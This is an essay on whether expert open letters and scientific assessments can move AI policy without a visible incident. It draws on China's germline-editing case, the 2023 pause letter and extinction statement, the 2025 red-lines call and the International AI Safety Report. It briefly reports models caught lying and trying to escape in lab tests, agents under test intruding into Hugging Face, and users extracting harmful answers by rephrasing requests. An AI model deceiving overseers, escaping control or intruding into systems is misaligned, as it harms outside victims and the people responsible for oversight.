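# Expert Warnings and Scientific Assessments as Substitutes for Visible AI Incidents

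## What a visible incident does, and what an expert warning would have to replace

Governments have often written safety rules for a technology only after an accident. Experts who see the danger earlier can try to persuade governments to act before one happens, mainly through expert statements and scientific assessments. An expert statement is a short text, signed by named experts, that expresses a shared judgement or demand. If it is addressed to the public or to decision-makers, it is an open letter. In a scientific assessment, which takes longer, an appointed group of experts reviews the evidence systematically and reports to governments. Researchers have used both to warn about advanced artificial intelligence. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether such texts can substitute for a visible incident, meaning a harmful or alarming event involving AI that the public and lawmakers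 learn about.

Human embryo editing is a recent case in which experts gave their warning before the incident. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, and a child who grows from an edited embryo passes the change on to later generations. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on it in Washington. The organising committee concluded, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), that any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. The members worried about inaccurate edits, embryos in which only some cells carry the change, and alterations that would be hard to remove from the population. They also asked for a standing international forum.

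China's 2003 guidelines on embryonic stem cell research were weaker than the bans many countries already had by then. They prohibited clinical trials of this kind, but a scientist who broke them faced no specific charge or sentence (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to protect them against HIV. A day later more than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars signed a joint statement against the experiment (*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*). The organisers of a second summit, then meeting in Hong Kong, called the procedure irresponsible and again asked for a forum (National Academies, *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit*, 2018).

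This time the Chinese state acted. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. A new Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, included an article on research with human genes and embryos, and in December 2020 the legislature made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The penalty is up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious and three to seven if they are particularly serious, but the law does not define "serious" (Xue and Shang, 2022, *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*).

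The 2015 warning did influence later policy, though. In 2024 a Chinese government ethics committee issued guidelines that permit clinical research only once the risks and alternatives are understood, safety is resolved and there is broad social consensus, which is nearly the wording of the Washington summit. Experts had written the content of the rule, but it took a scandal to give it force. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, concludes that consensus without enforcement fails as soon as one person decides to go ahead alone. That fits China, but it fits Britain less well because Parliament had already passed a law on human embryology in 1990.

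### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists call an event like the 2018 announcement a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed it to make it measurable. Under his definition, quoted in full in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and affects a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at virtually the same moment. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which of them will matter. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings capture the agenda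 but seldom change the law. Birkland (2019) writes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper he labels a work in progress, that events do not make new policies by themselves.

A policy window is Kingdon's term for the short period in which policy change becomes possible. A window opens when three separate streams meet: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. It can open through a focusing event or through a shift in an indicator such as the unemployment rate, which is the more natural route for a scientific assessment. Most windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), who add that specialists may need to have a solution ready before an issue gets attention. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews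 later work that distinguishes a window for getting a proposal onto the agenda from a window for passing it, where veto powers and party numbers matter more.

### The four jobs of an incident

For people who want regulation, an incident draws attention, supplies evidence, shows who is responsible, and creates public demand for prompt action.

Expert statements are designed to attract attention. Kingdon wrote that a disaster can "simply bowl over everything standing in the way" of its place on the agenda. A statement has no such force, but it can win headlines, especially if the signatories are eminent or have something to lose by signing. Kingdon also thought that symbols catch on when they capture something people already half sense, so a statement probably works best when some worry already exists. Its subject matters too. Signé cites a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, who found that public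 attention to AI on social media influenced the agenda of the US Congress when people discussed economic effects but not when they discussed ethics. Warnings about catastrophe may follow either pattern. Scientific assessments are poor at attracting attention because few people outside government read them.

Experts provide better evidence than a visible incident does. The 2018 births of gene-edited babies taught the world little about whether embryo editing is safe, and the organisers of the Hong Kong summit had to ask for an independent check that the edits had happened at all. The births did prove that somebody would go ahead, when, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes, people had assumed that nobody would dare. An assessment can cover harms that have not yet occurred and grade how well researchers understand each one, while a signed statement mostly shows what the signatories believe.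 Both have the weakness that readers must trust the experts, at a time when governments must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

According to DeLeo and colleagues, cases of swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 rose so quickly that they put the diseases on the policy agenda much as a sudden disaster would. Fast-rising measurements of what AI systems can do might have a similar effect, though test scores are much easier to ignore than counts of the sick and the dead.

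Responsibility is harder for a text to establish. The germline case involved a man, a laboratory, two colleagues who stood trial with him, and an obvious gap in the law. Expert texts tend to describe a risk that a whole industry creates, and the word "developers" doesn't identify anyone in particular. An assessment could identify the gap in the law, which may matter more than identifying a culprit. Incidents don't always establish responsibility either. DeLeo and colleagues observe that officials can use the suddenness of a disaster to present it as bad luck, and scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19 after millions of deaths.

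The last job, public demand with a deadline, looks the hardest to replace. The He Jiankui affair made the Chinese public aware of how weak the rules and penalties were, according to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, and two draft regulations were in circulation within a year. After such an event, both sides know that time is short. Birkland describes advocates hurrying to attach their proposal to the event while opponents slow things down so that debate shifts from alarm to the drawbacks of acting. An expert letter can set a date, but a government that misses it usually faces no consequences. Experts can take advantage of an existing deadline by publishing just before a summit or a vote, but only if one is already scheduled.

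### When the danger appears inside a company

Birkland's definition assumes that policymakers and the public learn of an event at the same time, which fits AI badly because the company may know long before either of them. Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, before or without public release. If a model first shows a dangerous capability there, it may have been in use for some time before anyone outside hears of it, and there may be no visible incident until the harm is large.

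The GW Regulatory Studies Center's general worry is that AI systems might cross dangerous thresholds before anyone in authority recognises it. As a precedent, its commentary cites the Morris worm of 1988, a self-replicating program that a graduate student released by accident and that halted about a tenth of the early internet in under 24 hours. No agency was watching for such a thing, because no one had thought it plausible. The worm's effects were at least visible. He Jiankui's work became public because he chose to present it, and the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under test reached outside victims. When a model quietly gives its developer a dangerous capability, there is no public presentation and there are no outside victims.

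In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI developers have an incentive to play down alarming results "even in their own minds". This makes expert warnings more necessary but also harder to produce, since outside scientists cannot assess what a company does not show them, and the experts who do have access are often its employees.

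### The dispute over warning shots

In AI policy, a warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that could persuade governments to act in time. Some people expect no serious action without one. They reason that AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction to most politicians, and that only a concrete event will make it credible. Their favourite precedent is Chernobyl, after which states adopted two binding conventions, on early notification and on assistance, within five months of the 1986 explosion. Chernobyl is a limited precedent, because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could draft the texts, and radioactive fallout had crossed borders. The 2011 Fukushima accident, also rated at the maximum severity, led to a non-binding action plan.

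Others, including Yudkowsky and Soares, doubt that a useful warning shot will come, or that people would understand it if it did. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would come from a weaker system and would tempt people to draw the wrong conclusion. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, for example, companies could answer that the world needs better AI to defend against pathogens. They add that laboratory tests have already caught models lying and trying to escape, and that the reaction was "a collective shrug". Their main historical example is COVID-19, which might have come from a laboratory and still did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. The example is fair, though they concede that by 2025 the United States had become inclined to stop funding such research. They also allow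 that a minor disaster could set off a harsh response if people in government had prepared one, as some in Washington had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

A third position is that governments do not need a warning shot. Its proponents argue that politicians could wait for oil spills or reactor accidents before acting because their own lives were not at stake, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Leaders who realised this, they say, would treat the risk as they treat a possible war with a rival power. They cite nuclear weapons as a precedent, since governments understood their destructive potential before the first detonation. They also expect concern to keep growing for other reasons, including job losses.

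The nuclear comparison is weaker than its defenders suppose. Governments that recognized the bomb's potential early responded by building one. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected its conditions and had its own bomb by 1949. The GW Regulatory Studies Center recounts that effective treaties came only after the near-miss of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

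The main objection, however, is that politicians may not come to believe that their lives are in danger, which the argument requires them to realise. Critics say that beliefs of this kind are mostly emotional, and that they shift after something visceral and rarely in response to abstract predictions. A politician can read that experts fear extinction, accept that they are sincere, and go on as before. Some of these critics think a detailed fictional scenario might be visceral enough. If so, a disaster and a technical report are not the only options. The germline case gives the objection some support, since three years of agreed warnings did not make China change its criminal law. But nobody had told Chinese legislators that embryo editing could kill them, so the case does not test the third position's central claim.

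### A scale of response and three tests

Asking whether a warning "worked" is too vague, because a speech in parliament and a prison sentence could both count. A five-step scale of government response distinguishes between such responses. Human germline editing in China provides an example of every step.

| Step | What counts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Officials or lawmakers take up the issue | The Ministry of Justice funded five research projects on genome-editing policy in 2019 |
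| New institutions | A government creates a body to deal with the issue | The National Ethics Committee for Science and Technology, planned in July 2019 and founded in October 2021 |
| Voluntary commitments | Pledges or guidelines without legal penalties | The 2003 stem cell guidelines, which He Jiankui broke |
| Binding law | A rule with penalties | The crime of implanting an edited embryo, in force since 1 March 2021 |
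| Enforcement | Authorities apply a rule to someone | The prison sentence of December 2019 |

The order is from weak to strong and may not be chronological. For example, the Shenzhen court applied an older law on unlicensed medicine fourteen months before the law creating the new crime took effect.

A high place on the scale does not prove that a warning or an incident caused the response. Three tests help establish the cause, and the germline case shows why all three are needed. The first is whether the response was already under way before the warning or incident. According to Zou and colleagues, China's science ministry submitted a draft of new regulations on human genetic resources in January 2016, so work on them began well before the scandal, even though they were issued six months after it, in May 2019. The new crime does look like a reaction to the scandal, because it describes almost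 exactly what He Jiankui did.

The second test is whether something else could explain the policy. China passed a Biosecurity Law in 2020, in the first year of a pandemic, so the scandal can be only part of the reason for it. In other cases the rival explanation might be an election, an industry that has found a cheaper substitute, or a separate incident that happened just as the experts published.

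The third test is how long the response lasted. Birkland has looked for an event's effects in the two years after it. That is a reasonable minimum, though he accepts that some effects take much longer and others fade almost at once. In China the criminal provision stayed in force after the outrage faded, but attitudes have loosened somewhat. Zou and colleagues read the 2024 guidelines as friendlier to innovation than earlier policy, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

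## The open letters and statements of 2023 to 2025

AI researchers issued two public warnings in the spring of 2023, ten weeks apart. No disaster had occurred that they could cite, but the American company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The year is a useful test of whether experts can move governments without a visible incident. The test is imperfect because ChatGPT had some features of a focusing event: it was sudden, it suggested that future harm was possible, and officials learned of it at the same time as the public.

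### The pause letter

The first warning was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on extreme risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute approached them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

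The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If companies could not arrange it quickly, they said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols. The signatories also asked policymakers for measures including a dedicated regulator, tracking of very capable systems and large computing facilities, watermarks, certification, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review might "at some point" become important before training new systems, and said that point had arrived.

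"Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Its FAQs suggested measuring power by the total computation used in training, which most researchers accepted as a rough proxy.

The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* reported that early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. By the end of March the institute claimed more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, and the counter on its website later passed 31,000 signatures. Some early signatures were fake because somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and malicious users added the names of people who had not signed.

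No laboratory paused. Google announced in May that it was already training Gemini, its next large model, and Musk launched an AI company in July. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did say in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but this was to correct an early version of the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. *Extinction risk*, a newsletter item about the second warning, noted that few chief executives were volunteering to slow down.

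The institute also aimed to build political will, and it conceded that its wider proposals would take longer than six months. The letter had modest results on this front. UNESCO cited it when urging member states to move faster on its principles for AI ethics. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns, though they rejected its more alarmist claims. They asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a global summit on AI.

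The White House was less receptive, and its press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said the administration's existing blueprint already addressed a number of the challenges in the letter, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. A day later, a reporter read out a prediction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed, as Asher (2023) describes in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*.

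### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the second warning, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton first among more than 350 signatories. The two had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so the heads of the three leading laboratories were publicly calling their own field a possible cause of human extinction. Other signatories included pandemic researchers, nuclear scientists, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia.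 No one from Meta's leadership signed, and neither did Yann LeCun, a Meta scientist who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might open up discussion. They also wanted it to be "common knowledge" that many experts took these risks seriously, a term that comes from game theory. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would find it ridiculous, and a list of 350 names lets her and everyone else see that they would not. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, gives the less flattering reason that one sentence was perhaps all so many people could agree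 on.

The pause letter's demand was specific enough to fail publicly, and after six months anyone could see that the laboratories had carried on. Specific demands also give opponents something to attack, and within days the institute had to answer the objection that other countries would catch up. However, officials can use a list of measures. The American executive order of October 2023 included both computing thresholds and work on watermarks, though neither idea originated with the letter.

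A bare claim about priorities is almost impossible to refuse. The three laboratory heads, none of whom had signed the pause letter, could sign this one without committing to do anything. DW pointed out that the signatories did not explain what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it. A government could therefore respond with a few supportive words, and nobody could show that it had fallen short.

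### Five months of government response

The organisers timed publication well, since American and European officials were meeting in Sweden that day to discuss technology, including AI. But the first response came from London, where Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, reposted the statement with the comment "The government is looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that the reports would concern people and that he wanted to reassure them, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The next day, a reporter asked John Kirby of the National Security Council whether his colleagues took the warning seriously. Kirby said they were taking it "extremely seriously" and mentioned an earlier White House meeting with company heads, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023).

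On 7 June, eight days after the statement, Britain announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. Sunak was still careful when asked at London Tech Week a few days later whether he believed in an existential risk. He talked first about jobs and misuse, and then about "very significant risks that some would call existential", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

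In July seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary promises to the White House, one of which was to do security testing of their models before release. On 13 September von der Leyen read the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She proposed an international body for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.

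The busiest week began on 26 October 2023, when Rishi Sunak quoted the statement word for word in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He also published the government's own analysis of AI risks and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order requiring companies that trained models above a very high computing threshold to notify the government and share their safety test results. The order used powers from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law.

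On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak had been pressing them to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely got his wording, as the signatories accepted that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the word "extinction" no longer appeared. The United States announced its own safety institute the same day, and governments commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI.

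On the five-step scale, governments went from attention to new institutions and voluntary commitments within half a year. The American order came closest to binding law. By January 2024 the White House said it had begun using the order to compel reports from developers, but the detailed rule that would have made this routine remained a draft. No government penalised a company under any of these measures.

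### What moved the officials

Much of this had begun before 30 May. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), their joint communiqué, listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. He had also raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan. The safety institute grew out of a taskforce to which his government had committed £100 million in April. So the statement cannot have introduced him to the idea of existential risk, and it did not create the taskforce.

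The American chronology is similar. Biden discussed the dangers of AI with his science advisers at the start of April, as Miller (2023) reports in *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’*, and Vice President Harris met the heads of the leading companies on 4 May. The organisers of the statement nevertheless saw a turning point. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* contrasts Jean-Pierre's laughter in March with the administration's new national plan for AI research, which called for work on the "existential risk" of artificial general intelligence. But the White House had published that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement. The laughter is also weak evidence of the administration's view in March, because Jean-Pierre was reacting at least partly to the reporter's theatrical delivery.

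American officials described their own motives in terms of products. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), a senior official attributed the measures of 4 May to the accelerating pace of innovation and the new tools reaching the market. Jean-Pierre said that day that Biden had been "extensively briefed on ChatGPT", according to PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, later told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself, heard how software could clone a voice, and watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David. Reed said the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about. An aide's anecdote is weak evidence, but it fits some critics' view that politicians respond to visceral things, such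 as fiction, before they respond to signed statements.

Sunak's account suggests that the experts had more influence. He told his audience in October that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". This is the clearest case of a head of government naming an AI warning as a reason for policy. But politicians also cite authorities to justify decisions they have already made, and by then Sunak had been planning the summit for months. The people he cited were developers, three of whom had raised the same concern with him in Downing Street before any statement existed. Expert opinion may well have influenced Sunak, mainly through private meetings, and the public text may have mattered because it let him say so without sounding eccentric.

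The EU AI Act, the only binding law of the period with penalties for AI companies, owes the least to either text. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and legislators added duties for makers of large general-purpose models while ChatGPT was in the headlines. Judging by the reply from the dozen members of the European Parliament, the pause letter had some influence on the mood of those negotiations, but legislators had other reasons to act.

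In March 2023 British ministers published a light-touch plan that relied on existing regulators. By November the country had a public laboratory for testing the most advanced models, although no visible AI incident had occurred in between. The change probably resulted from a combination of ChatGPT, AI lab heads' direct access to government, Sunak's wish for British leadership after Brexit, and a wave of expert alarm in which the statement was the most quotable item. Sunak refused to drop the presumption against new law, which the signatories had not asked him to change.

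### What lasted

The reversal began in the United States with an election. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. About sixty countries signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text was too vague on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

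| Response of 2023 | Step on the scale | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Safety Institute | New institution | Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025; it still tests models |
| US AI Safety Institute | New institution | The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| Promises by seven US companies | Voluntary commitments | Sixteen companies from several countries made further promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 |
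| Bletchley Declaration | Voluntary commitments | The summits continued, with less emphasis on safety |
| US executive order | Closest to binding law | Trump revoked it after less than fifteen months |

The institutes outlasted Biden's order. A new president could cancel the order with a signature, whereas the institutes had staff, equipment and agreements with companies. They were also useful to ministers who did not worry about extinction, because any government with security services values a team that can check whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons. The institutes' new names reflect this. The British institute dropped its work on bias at the same time, during a turn towards national security in which concern about extinction was also losing favour. This case therefore does not fit the critics' claim that extinction talk crowds out present harms.

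The signatories had no means of defending what they had helped to start. The extinction statement was one sentence, and a new administration could stop quoting it. After a visible incident, opponents of regulation have to contend with victims, investigations and sometimes a statute.

### The two statements of 2025

On 22 September 2025 a different group of organisers (the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley) launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations during the General Assembly's high-level week. The signatories made a more concrete demand, urging governments to agree internationally by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement.

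More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The totals later passed 300 people and 90 organisations. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The three chief executives who signed in 2023 are not among the campaign's featured signatories.

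The organisers had learned from both earlier texts. Like the pause letter, the call set a deadline, but it allowed more time and addressed governments, which can make treaties, instead of competing companies. The organisers endorsed no particular red lines, left the definitions to scientists and diplomats, and gave only examples, such as bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, on lethal weapons without human control, on systems that pose as human, and on the generation of child abuse images. Several of these concern harm that is already happening. The launch material also cited recent cases of delusion and suicide involving AI as early signs of worse to come. The pause letter's FAQs had likewise cited a report of a man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot, so experts who warn of future disasters evidently feel they need incidents too, even small-scale ones.

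Governments did little in response. The United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance three days after the launch, but this was not a reply, since member states had agreed to create the dialogue in August. At the opening, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke of technology that had recently seemed like science fiction and compared it with the printing press and the Industrial Revolution (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). The nearest thing to an American answer came that week, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. By early October 2026, with under three months left before the deadline, governments had announced no agreement on red lines.

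The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can happen safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed it, as did the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, who advised Obama and Biden, and Prince Harry.

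The 2025 superintelligence statement is as brief as the second warning of 2023 and as blunt as the first, the pause letter. The pause letter set a time limit, but this statement sets conditions, so nobody can wait it out. It also avoids the question of what counts as more powerful than GPT-4, though it raises the equally hard question of who decides that a consensus exists. The conditions closely resemble those that the 2015 Washington summit set for embryo editing, and the pause letter had cited germline modification as a technology that society managed to hold back. The precedent is awkward because China made the practice a crime only after a scandal. No government is known to have adopted the superintelligence demand. Unlike these earlier texts, the letters of 2026 could cite incidents.

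### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics objected to the extinction statement within weeks. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing damage, and called fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive". The worry is that discussing extinction takes newspaper space and legislators' time away from biased software, disinformation and lost jobs. A House of Lords committee judged the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not divert policymakers from nearer dangers, though it accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, adds a complaint from the global South that framing AI as an extinction risk encourages investment by rich countries and overlooks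 people who are already being harmed.

Supporters of the statement gave three replies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that regulators could handle urgent present harms and future ones together. The center's newsletter argued that the remedies overlap, since legal liability for developers would cover both copyright infringement and help with chemical weapons, and letting humans override automated decisions guards against both bias and runaway agents. *Big bang, low bar* defends paying attention to future harms on a principle of risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The editors of *Nature* would therefore have to show that the risk is negligible, not just call it hypothetical. Sunak used nearly the same reasoning in October 2023.

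The distraction claim is at least partly empirical, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate social effects, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned participants much more throughout.

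This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a frightened public forgets about bias. The effect on institutions matters more for policy, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, notes that the experiment leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites other research in which influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. A committee with limited time has to choose which problems to address, even if its members worry about both. Hoes claimed only that long-term warnings do not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

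The record of 2023 gives the institutional version a little support. Biden's order had long sections on discrimination, privacy and workers as well as rules for the largest models, and Sunak promised that his institute would study everything from bias to loss of control. It is impossible to know whether British ministers would have spent the taskforce's £100 million on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, but it seems unlikely given their reluctance to regulate.

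*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques the argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms by fueling hype and investment and giving technology executives a prominent voice. For each supposed effect, the philosophers ask whether it happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone if so. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and it then prompted the fears. They allow that extinction talk could distract to some extent if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist yet and openly plays down current harm. The press release of May 2023 does not fit that description, because it called for action on harms that people were already feeling. The statement itself comes closer, because it addresses only extinction.

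Such warnings may also fail to hold the public's interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. They say people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect extinction to their own lives, but become more concerned when the subject is employment, relationships or mental health. They support this with tests of actual campaign messages, though they work for advocacy and communications organisations with a professional interest in better messaging. Still, their conclusion fits Schiff's finding that Congress responded to public discussion of AI's economic effects. The wider range of red lines in the 2025 call suggests that its organisers had reached a similar view.

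### Whether the warnings served the companies that signed

The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei made the statement famous and also made people suspicious of it. An article in The Wire Science asked why Dr Frankenstein was holding the pitchfork. One answer it offered is that executives find it far easier to draw attention to a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm their products already do. Critics could also point to Altman, who had been calling for regulation while threatening to withdraw from Europe over the AI Act, a threat he then softened, as DW noted on the day the statement appeared.

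Self-interest does not explain every signature. Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak more freely, and most of the academics had nothing to sell. Meta's leaders did not sign, though Meta would have gained as much as its rivals from talk that made AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms when these threaten their brands, and that OpenAI's restrictive agreements with its staff covered criticism of every kind, which would be odd if the company wanted to be associated with extinction risk. It also grants that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation can divert attention from present harm.

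The critics' stronger point is that the heads of the leading laboratories signed the text that asked nothing of them, but not the one that would have required a sacrifice. Their signatures still gave the statement its weight, since Sunak relied on the fact that the developers themselves were worried. If the organisers had insisted on a binding demand, they would probably have lost these signatures, and with them the argument that worked best on him. In the same speech, Sunak praised the companies for giving Britain privileged access to their models, which no law required them to do.

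## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

The 2023 letters were too short to present much evidence, and the extinction statement presented none. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments commissioned a review of what scientists know about advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. The latest edition, from February 2026, has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The United Nations later created its own scientific panel, which published its first findings in July 2026. A minister can dismiss an open letter as lobbying more easily than a review that governments ordered, so these two assessments show what expert evidence can do under fairly good conditions.

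### Who writes the Safety Report

The British government commissioned the report and provides its secretariat through the AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio has chaired the report from the beginning. His views were already public when governments chose him, because he had signed both warnings of 2023, so readers need assurance from the report's procedure that the text is not simply his opinion.

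Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how the report is written. A team of just over thirty people, mostly from universities, think tanks and non-profits, writes the text, and outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sends a full draft to nominees of governments and international bodies, two dozen senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers accept the comments they think appropriate, and Bengio has final responsibility. The 2026 edition's count of "over 100" experts includes the advisers as well as the writers.

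Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) nominated advisers for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The advisers give only technical feedback. A government can object that a passage is wrong but cannot remove it, and taking part does not mean endorsing the report. In climate science, by contrast, governments approve the most important summary line by line.

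The writers also make no policy recommendations. They explain, for example, that users can still get harmful answers out of a model by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, and that several safeguards work better than one, but they do not discuss whether a law should require any of them. This restraint probably made such a broad membership possible. China and Britain can both nominate people to a body that will not tell them which policies to adopt, and the senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such warnings.

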